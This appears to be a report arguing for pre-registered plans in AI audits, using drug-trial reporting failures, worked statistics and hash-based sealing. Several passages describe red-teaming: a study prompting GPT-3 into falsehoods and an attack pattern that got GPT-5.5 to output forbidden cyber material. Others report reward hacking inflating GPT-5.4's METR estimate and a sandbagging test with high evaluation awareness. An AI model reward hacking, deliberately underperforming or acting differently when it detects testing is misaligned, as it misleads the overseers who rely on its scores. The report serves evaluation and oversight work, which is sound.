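They had to write about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the articles left out 354 outcomes the researchers had specified in advance and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. The count gives primary outcomes, a trial's main measures, the same weight as secondary ones such as a minor blood test, so it doesn't show how many articles gave a false account of whether the treatment worked.

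A trial's results can also differ between the registry and the journal article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials whose main results appeared in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result in the article differed from the one on ClinicalTrials.gov. Some of these differences may be trivial, and a difference alone does not show which version is right.

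Editors and reviewers at some of the most selective journals in medicine had access to the plans, but the journals still published the misreported articles. Publishing the plan for an AI audit would probably achieve little more unless a named person were responsible for checking the report against it.

### Missing results in the United States

By 2026, American sponsors had been required to report trial results for well over a decade. The FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to be subject to this requirement had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) noted that the agency had not disclosed which years it examined or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices.

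An independent tracker puts the share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) by TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results. TranspariMED explains that the law is badly written. The FDA must study each trial's files to learn whether the law applies, so the size of the problem is uncertain. New York City's law on hiring tools has a similar defect, since when an employer has posted no audit, outsiders often cannot tell whether the law covers it.

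The reasons for the missing results are also in dispute. Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) think such suppression happens in a limited number of cases. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility, or a sponsor that no longer exists. TranspariMED also sees little deliberate concealment at universities, where reporting a failed treatment does nothing for a researcher's career.

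The cause matters because forgetfulness only thins the evidence, whereas withholding failures slants it. The overall percentage cannot distinguish between these cases.

Even a weakly enforced law may have achieved something. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that leading British universities had registered on the American site and finished more than 395 days earlier. In October 2020, about nine in ten of these trials (1,468) had no results there, and by the study's count the American law covered only four of the 1,468. The FDA estimated that roughly three in ten of the trials covered by the law lacked results. The comparison is rough, because the universities may have published some results elsewhere and no law obliged them to use the American site for most of these trials. Still, it suggests that researchers will register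 a trial, as the journals demand, and then feel no pressure to report the results.

ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the legal reporting duty does not apply to most of them, including observational studies and the earliest drug trials.

When results do appear, they are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogues 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. The average time from completion to public results exceeded one year, the standard legal limit. Some of these delays may be lawful extensions.

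### Penalties that nobody has paid

The FDA's first formal step against a sponsor that misses a deadline is to send a pre-notice, a letter inviting the sponsor to correct the problem. If the agency concludes that the sponsor broke the law, it issues a notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then risks civil or criminal action as well as fines and the loss of grants, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026).

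On March 30, 2026, the FDA took the milder step of sending automated reminders to everyone whose results appeared to be missing or stuck in quality control. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of enforcement actions included eight recipients of formal notices and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October.

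| Step | How often the FDA has used it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | To more than 2,200 companies and researchers, about more than 3,000 trials, in March 2026 | FDA |
| Pre-notice | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 | Wicks and Clissold |
| Notice of noncompliance | 8 from 2021 to April 2026 | Wicks and Clissold |
| Fine | None by May 2026 | TranspariMED |

The FDA's enforcement record gives sponsors with overdue results little reason to expect a fine of $10,000 a day. The agency has sent about 18 pre-notices a year. If about 3,000 trials are overdue at any time, each has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of receiving a pre-notice in a given year, and about a 1 in 1,900 chance of receiving a formal notice.

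The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency set up a public dashboard of pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. The reminders took less work than formal action because the FDA did not first have to establish that each trial fell under the law. TranspariMED had suggested this approach and expects it to produce hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, the New York University law professor behind the petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

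### What public trackers achieved

The FDA did not track compliance publicly, so researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute did. Their site, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists trials by sponsor, shows how many days overdue each trial's results are, and totals the fines the government could have imposed. Turner and colleagues cited its total of more than $5 billion in their 2022 paper. The site was still being updated in November 2026.

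The tracker turned an obscure breach of the law into a number that journalists and campaigners could use. It is less clear whether it also made sponsors report. A sponsor that posts results after appearing on the list may have done so because of the list, a reminder from the regulator, or its own slow procedures. The best test would compare similar sponsors with and without public exposure, but the tracker names everybody, so there is no unexposed group.

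Europe offers some evidence that publicly exposing missing trial results works when a regulator follows up. When researchers launched a tracker for the EU's register in September 2018, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was already planning to pursue late sponsors, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Targets Sponsors That Post Trial Results Too Late* (2018). TranspariMED later asked regulators in ten EU countries what they were doing about missing results. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, TranspariMED judged the prompts sent by some regulators "remarkably successful", while four others appeared to do little or nothing. TranspariMED had campaigned for such prompts, so it is not a neutral judge.

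The present EU law gives regulators more power, but the early results are poor. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the first study of compliance on the new EU portal, which found that fewer than half of the drug trials that owed results had fully complied on time. Some sponsors uploaded no scientific summary. Others uploaded one without the number of participants or any data on the primary outcome, blacked out the data, or wrote that the analysis was still under way. TranspariMED concluded that regulators were apparently not reading the documents. A registry that records only whether a file has arrived would count a trial with an empty summary as compliant.

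In June 2026 a coalition of 20 health groups wrote to the EMA demanding action. The EMA and its partners replied that the member states, the European Commission and the agency share responsibility for monitoring, which means each can wait for the others. The EMA did begin emailing sponsors when results fell due, and it promised to publish reporting rates by the end of 2026. According to Citeline, it had not yet agreed to a public dashboard naming sponsors.

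Public institutions sometimes have a worse reporting record than companies. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), 69% of private-sector French trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials. Hospitals and universities have less to gain from hiding a failed drug, so neglect probably explains much of their failure to report. Paris's public hospital group has since promised to publish the results of all the trials it funds by 2028.

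### When registration changed behaviour

The journals' 2005 registration rule produced the fastest change. Turner and colleagues cite a 73% increase in registrations within five months that year. An editor could enforce the rule by asking for a registry number, whereas the FDA must investigate a trial before it can fine the sponsor. The journals' sanction was easier to apply and more credible, although Turner and colleagues note that many journals still publish trials registered late or not at all.

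Timing also helps explain why registration has done better than the reporting of results. European sponsors register while they still need permission to run the trial. After the trial, they have the data they wanted, and the regulator must chase them for the results. A registry can avoid some of this chasing if it obtains a binding commitment from sponsors, while they still need permission or access, to publish their results.

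Early registration does little good if the entry is vague. Investigators in the NHLBI trials could not present a success on a secondary measure as their main finding because they had named one primary outcome. The desvenlafaxine article shows that even naming the outcome is not enough if researchers can change the method of analysis and still present the result as a success. Turner and colleagues could identify the change because the FDA's files recorded both the original method and its result.

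That comparison took place long after doctors had begun to prescribe the drug. The COMPare researchers wrote to journals as the articles appeared, but they could not make editors correct anything. The FDA has the plans, compares them with the results before a drug goes on sale, and can refuse approval.

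## What should an AI audit plan fix before testing begins?

AI auditors need a more detailed plan than drug researchers do because AI auditing has no customary test of success. The plan should fix the claim being tested, the exact system, the test set-up, the cases and their number, the grading method, and the result that counts as a pass. It should also specify what the auditors may change during the audit, since some changes are unavoidable and a few improve it.

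### The six phases of PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues believe that their protocol, PREP-Eval, is the first standard process for AI evaluation that includes pre-registration. They took its structure from CRISP-DM, a late-1990s procedure for data-mining projects, and suggest that PREP-Eval could supply the requirements for an evaluation contract.

In phase 1, the evaluators write down why they are testing and, separately, what they will measure. Many evaluations start from the measure and never state the purpose, which can bias everything that follows. The evaluators also list their budget, their access to the system, the risks to the project, and any expectations that might influence their choices. In phase 2, they choose their methods, justify them by more than their popularity, and specify the analysis. In phase 3, they write the project plan and deposit all of this in a time-stamped repository.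 They can leave out sensitive details, and can make the plan public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party.

Testing comes in phase 4, usually after a small pilot, and analysis in phase 5. In phase 6 the evaluators draw conclusions, explain every departure from the registered plan, and file the final report alongside that plan.

The protocol is deliberately flexible, and Carro and colleagues consider any departure acceptable if the evaluators can explain it clearly. In phase 5, the evaluators may even look through the data before running the planned analysis and revise the analysis based on what they find. That is normal in research, but in an audit, this is when a company disappointed by the data would most want a more favorable measure. The report should therefore explain any change and also give the result that the original analysis would have produced.

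An auditor would also need to add a pass mark, because an evaluator could complete all six phases of the protocol without stating what score the system needs. The protocol's success criteria mostly concern the quality of the evaluation, such as how narrow its margins of error must be. Carro and colleagues leave out how to decide from the results whether a system is fit for use, because a 1% error rate may be acceptable in an image classifier but catastrophic in a self-driving car.

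### A plan for making GPT-3 say false things

One of the protocol's six worked examples shows what happens when a plan is vague. Carro and colleagues applied PREP-Eval to a 2023 study of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, in which Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, state obvious falsehoods.

In the reconstructed plan, the goal is to learn how vulnerable GPT-3 is. The technical objective is to raise its share of false statements from the usual 30% to more than 70%, using prompts with "some diversity". Human annotators labelled 20,000 statements from GPT-3 as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts statements automatically. They then trained a second program to write prompts, rewarding it when the classifier judged GPT-3's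 response false. Finally, they compared 100 of the second program's prompts with 100 ordinary ones.

The new prompts produced falsehoods 74% of the time, against 30% for the ordinary ones, so the study met its 70% target. But with only 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could easily be below the target. The plan did not specify whether the estimate or the whole interval had to meet the target. It also had no measure of diversity, and most of the prompts turned out to concern Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama. The researchers judged the final 100 responses themselves, which a plan for an independent audit should rule out.

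When the researchers replaced the human labels with labels from ChatGPT, the reported share of falsehoods rose from 17% to 76%. But the responses were no more untruthful than usual, and many prompts and responses were toxic or resembled scraps of computer code. A team that could choose its labelling method after testing might have made 76% its main result because it looks like a bigger success.

Nobody had registered a plan for this study, and Carro and colleagues wrote their plan after the study was published. Readers therefore can't tell whether 70% was a real target or a round number just below a known result.

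### What government guidance asks for

Evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They should also precisely define the ability they want to measure in advance, because the definition limits what they can later claim. The network advises outside evaluators, and its members include public bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

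For more detail on setting objectives, the network refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests from NIST, the US standards agency. The network's guidance links to the guide's first public draft, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described in February 2026 as recently released for public comment. The network drew on the guide for the principles that test results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

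To keep results comparable, evaluators must score every model by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. They may also need to refine a scoring rubric after seeing early answers. The network wants them to record each such change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. An auditor can avoid most of the danger of changing the rubric by refining it on practice cases and freezing it before grading the cases that count.

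The guidance does not cover red-teaming or how to interpret results, and it leaves most questions about testing AI agents to other documents. It therefore gives auditors a good way to record changes but no way to set a pass mark.

Who writes the plan also matters, because a company could register an easy test, follow the plan exactly, and truthfully publish a pass. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of just checking an approach the company has selected. They also want to protect the criteria against gaming, which is a reason to keep the test questions out of any plan the developer can read.

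### A sample plan for a health-advice chatbot

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives harmful advice in under 1% of cases. An auditor could register the following plan.

| Part of the plan | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of the chatbot's answers to health questions contain harmful advice |
| System | The exact model version, standing instructions, search tool and safety filters that customers get |
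| Cases | 300 questions, picked at random from those that real users asked last month, with at most one per user |
| Harm | Advice that could lead to serious injury if the user followed it, including failure to send an emergency to hospital |
| Grading | Two doctors who do not know which company made the chatbot; a third settles disagreements |
| Refusals and errors | Doctors grade refusals like any other answer; questions from a reserve list replace those that hit a technical fault |
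| Pass mark | No harmful answers |
| Stopping rule | The auditor grades all 300 answers and adds no more |
| Exploratory work | Two days of red-teaming, which the auditor reports separately |

The rule on refusals prevents a chatbot from scoring well by refusing every question. Such a chatbot would never give bad advice in the ordinary sense, but its refusal could harm someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack.

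The number 300 comes from a calculation. If exactly 1% of the chatbot's answers were harmful, the probability of finding no harmful answers to 300 random questions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. For a worse chatbot, it would be lower. If the audit finds no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound is the rate r at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 and r = 0.99%. The auditor can therefore report that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, this method would wrongly pass the chatbot less than one time in twenty.

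This bound assumes that the questions were chosen at random. It would not hold for 300 questions that the company had picked, or for 300 versions of the same question. It also assumes that the doctors catch every harmful answer. If they catch only 80%, 300 clean answers support an upper bound of 1.24%, and the auditor needs 373 to support the claim.

With this sample, good chatbots would also often fail. One with a true rate of 0.5%, half what the company claims, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few failures separates good chatbots from bad ones much better.

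| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing: 300 cases, none harmful | Chance of passing: 2,000 cases, at most 12 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |

A company with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for the extra grading, but it must decide before testing. An auditor could validly require no harmful answers in 300 cases, or allow at most one in 473, since either rule gives a chatbot that gives harmful answers 1% of the time just under a 5% chance of passing. If the auditor instead starts with 300 cases and extends the sample to 473 only after finding one harmful answer, the chance of a false pass rises to 7.5%. The final report would still look the same as one from an auditor who had planned 473 cases from the start.

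### Picking the best of ten measures

Choosing among several measures does more damage than a flexible sample size. Suppose the auditor tests the chatbot on ten topics, such as drug doses, pregnancy and self-harm, and the chatbot isn't good enough on any of them but has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that it fails all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false pass, which the company can publish as the result.

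In practice, the measures would often overlap. A chatbot that got lucky on drug doses might well get lucky on pregnancy too, if many of the questions were about drugs in pregnancy. The chance of a false pass would then be between 5% and 40%.

The simplest solution is for the plan to name one primary measure, as drug trials do. The auditor can still report the other nine, but passing them doesn't change a fail on the primary measure. If the company wants credit for a pass on any of the ten, the auditor can make each test stricter by allowing it only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which keeps the overall chance just under 5%. With no harmful answers permitted, this takes 528 cases per measure, compared with 299 for a single measure at the usual 5%.

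### When the model changes

A developer can update a chatbot overnight, unlike a drug's chemical formula, which stays the same throughout a trial. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when a key condition is no longer met.

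An audit plan can also set rules for changes during testing. If the developer changes the model after 120 answers, the auditor should discard those answers and start again, because combined results from two versions would not accurately describe either one. The plan can exempt small changes, such as a new colour for the send button, if it lists them beforehand.

The plan should also set rules for retests. If a chatbot fails and the developer repairs it, the auditor should draw new questions, since the developer may have fixed only the answers that failed. Carro and colleagues recommend specifying at the start which tests will track progress during development and which will judge the finished model. Even with new questions, a developer that makes repeated attempts can pass by luck. If it submits five versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 22% chance that at least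 one will pass the 300-question test. The report on the version that passes should mention the earlier attempts.

Frequent updates also leave little time for writing plans. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not suit very short timelines or routine evaluations with settled methods and criteria. Many audits repeat the same tests on each new model, so an auditor could register one standing plan for them and then add only the version and date each time.

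### Red-teaming and the freedom to explore

Nobody can list in advance the attacks that a creative red team will invent. Carro and colleagues respond that pre-registration only distinguishes decisions made before the results from exploratory ones, but they concede that PREP-Eval is a poor fit for purely exploratory work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but remain free to choose specific methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. For example, an auditor who notices on the second day that a chatbot invents drug names should be able to investigate, regardless of the plan.

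An audit plan doesn't need to list every attack in advance. If a red team gets a chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, the transcript shows that this can happen, even if nobody planned the attack. But if the red team finds nothing, the result means little unless readers know how hard the team tried. The plan should therefore fix the number and expertise of the attackers, their hours, tools and access, and what counts as a serious failure. It should also commit the auditor to reporting every serious failure.

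OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a discovery of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Its experts then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a program that applied the pattern throughout long exchanges. They could hardly have described this program in a plan before finding the pattern.

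Discovering an attack in an exploratory test doesn't show how often it works on other requests. To find out, the auditor can write a short second plan that fixes a new set of requests and a measure of success, then run the attack on those requests as a confirmatory test.

### How the test set-up alters the score

An AI model's score also depends on its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let it carry out a task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's simulated cyberattacks when the harness condenses earlier work so that the model can keep track of a long task.

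The plan should also fix the token budget. Tokens are the small units of text that language models process, and a larger budget lets a model work for longer. According to OpenAI, when AISI raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could therefore ask for a small budget and publish an accurate but low score. OpenAI says evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound if more effort would still raise it.

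Similar differences appear in ordinary benchmark results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for GPT-5 on the same set of mathematics problems. They think differences in set-up are the likely cause. If the pass mark were 90%, the choice of set-up could decide whether GPT-5 passed.

The right set-up depends on the claim the audit is testing. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness for finding out what a model can do, a shared harness or fixed set of harnesses for comparing models, and the strongest credible attack for testing safeguards. The plan should name the claim first and then the harness and budget that suit it. If the auditor must experiment to get a model's best performance, the plan can fix the procedure for doing so, such as five rounds of adjustment on practice tasks, after which the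 set-up stays the same for the real test.

OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex. This is reasonable, because many people will use the model there, and a better harness can reveal dangerous abilities that a simple one would miss. But OpenAI is the company being audited, and higher scores can also help it sell the model, so the auditor should decide which set-up provides the main result.

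### Changing the analysis after the results

Sometimes the auditor learns from the results that the planned analysis was wrong. The nonprofit METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. When people reviewed the model's successes, they found that some came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

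A rule against changing anything after seeing the results would have left METR with the 13-hour figure, which was clearly the worse estimate. But the revision depended on human judgements about which successes were genuine, and it more than halved the result. A lower figure can also suit the developer because, although it makes GPT-5.4 look less useful to customers, it also makes the model look less capable of dangerous work on its own.

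An audit plan can require a review for reward hacking, define what counts as reward hacking, and commit the auditor to reporting the estimate of the model's ability both before and after the review. The review should cover failures as well as successes, because models sometimes fail when a task has missing files or unfair scoring, and reviewing only successes can only lower the estimate.

The auditor can also state in the plan how they will treat other signs of an invalid test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these tests, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised the test as one of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In comparison tests without that incentive, the figure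 was 0%. OpenAI acknowledges that this complicates the result. If an auditor set a limit on test awareness beforehand, their conclusion would be easier to defend.

The auditor needs a deviation log for unforeseen changes, with a dated record of every departure from the plan. The network asks for each change, the reason for it and its effect. An audit log should also record whether the auditor had seen any results before making the change, because a change made after seeing results may be an attempt to improve them. The log for the chatbot audit might look like this.

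| Day | Change | Reason | Results known? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Replaced four questions from the reserve list | A server fault cut off the answers | No | None expected |
| 4 | Discarded 120 answers and drew new questions | The developer updated the model | No | Audit took a week longer |
| 12 | Reclassified one answer from harmful to safe | A new medical guideline supports the advice | Yes | One harmful answer became none, so a fail became a pass |

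The change on day 12 may be medically correct, but the doctors re-examined only the one answer that kept the chatbot from passing. They should also apply the new guideline to the other 299 answers, some of which may now count as harmful. The report should state that the chatbot failed under the registered plan, with one harmful answer and an upper bound of about 1.6% on the rate of harmful answers, and then give the revised result and the reason for the change.

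### Do evaluators register their plans?

Reuel and colleagues gathered public records on 635 benchmarks, with 101,955 results for 5,816 models. The field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty for every benchmark.

The 0.0% figure is weak evidence that nobody registers plans. The researchers created the field themselves, and the databases that supply most of their information do not appear to cover it. The only other field they report at 0.0%, whether a benchmark is still maintained, relies on developers to volunteer the answer. The figure is also a count of benchmarks, whereas an audit plan concerns one examination of one system. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave pre-test commitments to other systems and hope to link their records to PREP-Eval once it is in use. At least one evaluator does register plans. According to Carro and colleagues, AISI said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration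 to speed up its work while maintaining quality.

The same database has better evidence on test set-ups. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for a few basic settings, such as maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of them. Records of AI agent tests never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Some of these details may exist in documents outside the database. Where they do not exist, a reader with a registered plan still could not check whether the evaluator had followed it.

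## How can outsiders check that the plan came before the results?

The simplest way to prove that an audit plan came before the results is to publish it before testing starts. But the auditee can then read it and tune the system to the test. Sealed registration is a compromise in which the auditor publishes evidence that the plan exists and releases the plan itself later. The technology is simple and mostly free, but it gives little protection unless someone counts the sealed plans and insists that the auditor open every one.

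### How companies game audits they can see coming

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) write in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that companies usually know when a regulator is auditing them or can easily find out. They cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets outsiders search for advertisements. Meta reportedly tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads it found. The regulators then found fewer scam ads, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

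A company may need to change very few answers to pass. Suppose a regulator checks whether a hiring tool approves men and women at similar rates, using 200 applications from each group. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so a company that exceeds the permitted gap by one point can pass by changing two of its 400 answers.

Publishing a measure can also help companies game it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a platform that must keep harmful posts away from children. Suppose a detector gives a harmful post a score of 0.85 in one wording and 0.10 in another, and the platform passes if the average score of what it shows is no more than 0.20. It could show nothing but harmful posts in the second wording and still pass. Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of a post the highest score that any version receives.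 If that score is at least 0.85 for every harmful post, at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of what a passing platform shows can be harmful. A measure built this way is much safer to publish, although they tested it on artificial catalogues and it depends on the auditor grouping equivalent posts correctly.

### What can be public from the start

Much of the plan can be published without giving the auditee anything to exploit. The auditee already knows who is auditing it and which system they are testing, and publishing these facts lets everyone else know that an audit is under way.

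| Part of the plan | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Question, auditor, system version, deadline for the report | At once |
| Number of cases and method of analysis | At once |
| Measure and grading rules | At once, unless the company could improve its score without improving the system |
| Pass mark | At once if a law or the company's own claim sets it; otherwise sometimes after testing |
| Test questions, answer keys, attack prompts | After testing, or later still if the auditor will reuse them or they are dangerous |

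Hiding the pass mark can help because a company that doesn't know it must cheat more to be sure of passing. In the hiring example, suppose the true gap is six points and the permitted gap is five. A company that knows the permitted gap changes two answers, but one that doesn't would have to change 12, removing the whole gap, to be certain of passing. Suppose also that the auditor already knows the tool's real answers for 20 of the 400 applications, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. Using Godinot and colleagues' formula, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%, for two changes and 1 − (1 − 12/400)²⁰, or about 46%, for 12. This assumes that the company can't recognise the 20 applications.

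*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) makes a related argument about the auditor's private knowledge of what honest answers should look like. A platform without that knowledge cannot tailor its false answers precisely to the auditor's expectations, but it can still change as few answers as possible and hope they look plausible.

The test questions must be hidden from the audited company as well as the public, so the auditor has to write the plan and keep the only copy. Even then, a company that runs the system on its own servers sees each question as it arrives. Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions, then using a cryptographic method that lets the auditor collect some of the answers without the company learning which ones. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to distort the audit as much. Their method assumes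 a regulator that can impose it, and an auditor working for the company may lack that power.

### Sealing a plan, step by step

Sealed registration uses a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even a comma produces a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

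1. The auditor finishes the plan, adds a long random number called a salt, and saves the file.
2. The auditor computes the file's hash.
3. An independent timestamp service receives the hash, adds the time and signs both. It never sees the plan.
4. The auditor enters the hash in an append-only public log, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so anyone with an earlier copy would notice if the operator rewrote the past.
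5. The auditor runs the tests.
6. The auditor publishes the original file, including the salt, alongside the report.

Anyone can then compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the one in the log. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for running this check on its own registered plans. If the hashes match, the file has not changed since the auditor sealed it. The reader still has to compare the plan with the report, because a matching hash does not show that the auditor followed the plan.

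### PRML, a small working example

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format from 2026 for sealing the main terms of an AI test, including the measure, the pass mark and a hash of the test data. The documentation for its command-line tool, falsify, gives the example of a test that requires at least 85% accuracy. The hash of that plan begins 9cb2a71b. If someone lowers the requirement to 80%, the hash changes to one beginning 77559d46 and the tool reports tampering.

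Users can have the hash timestamped and entered in Rekor, a public log. They can publish the plan immediately or keep it sealed and publish only the hash and the timestamps. In October 2026 the project registered six pass marks before the main run of a test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text. It later reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them.

A valid PRML receipt shows that the plan existed no later than the timestamp, and the hash reveals any later change. The project acknowledges that a receipt does not prove that the test came afterwards, that the reported result is true, or that the pass mark was sensible.

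Hardly anyone uses PRML. *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) reports that in May 2026 its developer set a public target of three outside contributors within two weeks and got none. The same post disclosed that a software error had made the project's registry show eight separate users when there were two. By November nobody had written an independent version of the software. In *independent cryptographic review of prml*, an appeal for money for an outside security check, the sole developer worried that after a successful review there would be "still nobody use PRML except me".

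These pages promote a project that seeks funding and sells services. The admissions about low use are credible because they don't help it raise money, but its evidence of demand deserves more caution. For example, the project reviewed 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme for testing AI and found that only three let a reader work out the rule for what counted as a good result. The count may well be right, but the project benefits from a low one.

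### The test may still have come first

A timestamp on a plan doesn't prove that the company hadn't already run the test secretly. In a single day, a company could run a test, write a plan around the result, timestamp the plan and then run the "official" test. Many AI tests are quick enough for this. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper about a model that writes database queries, lists when each plan was registered and when its first results came in, and some of these times are five minutes apart or less. The researchers kept these records themselves, and they disclose that they first saved one plan together with its results.

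Outsiders must take the researchers' word for the date of private records of this kind. As *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes, a hash proves that a document has not changed since someone hashed it, but not when they hashed it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls its own registration self-asserted because, until the researchers deposit their records in an archive, the dates come only from their private repository.

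An outside timestamp shows that the plan came first only if it dates from before the results. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) anchored its hashes in Bitcoin, whose public ledger provides dates that no single company controls. For three steps, the Bitcoin entry came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers must rely on the researchers' own logs for the order. An auditor can avoid this by waiting for the timestamp before starting the tests.

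A better protection is to make the plan depend on something that does not exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) studied researchers who adjust their prompts until a language model gives the answer they want. They proposed that these researchers register the whole experiment and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, about 73% of the set-ups that had produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next. The three also registered their own experiment in March 2026 and ran it on the next model released, Grok 4.20. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

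This works less well for an audit because a developer has its model long before the release and can rehearse in private. The auditor can instead register a large secret pool of questions and a rule for choosing among them, then choose using a public random number, such as a lottery draw, that comes out after the timestamp. Nobody can then know before the draw which questions will count, although a developer that obtained the whole pool could still use it to prepare.

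### Guessing a sealed pass mark

Although a hash can hide a long document very well, it hides a single number very badly. Suppose everything in a sealed plan is public except the pass mark, a whole number from 0 to 100. The auditee can hash all 101 possible plans on a laptop and find the one that matches in less than a second.

The salt prevents this attack. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) specifies a random salt of at least 128 bits. The auditee would then have to try every possible salt with every possible pass mark. A 128-bit salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so trying them all for just one pass mark would take around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses per second.

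Reilly also hashes each field of a record separately, with its own salt. An auditor who did the same could reveal the pass mark after the audit while keeping dangerous attack prompts sealed. Revealing one salt would not help anyone guess the other fields.

However, the salt creates a new way to hide a plan. Reilly's design lets an organisation erase personal data by destroying the original text and its salt, after which nobody can open the hash. In an audit, someone could destroy the salt of an inconvenient plan and claim to have lost it. A third party should therefore keep a copy, and if nobody can open a plan, it should be treated as if the auditor had refused to open it.

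### Ten sealed plans, one opened

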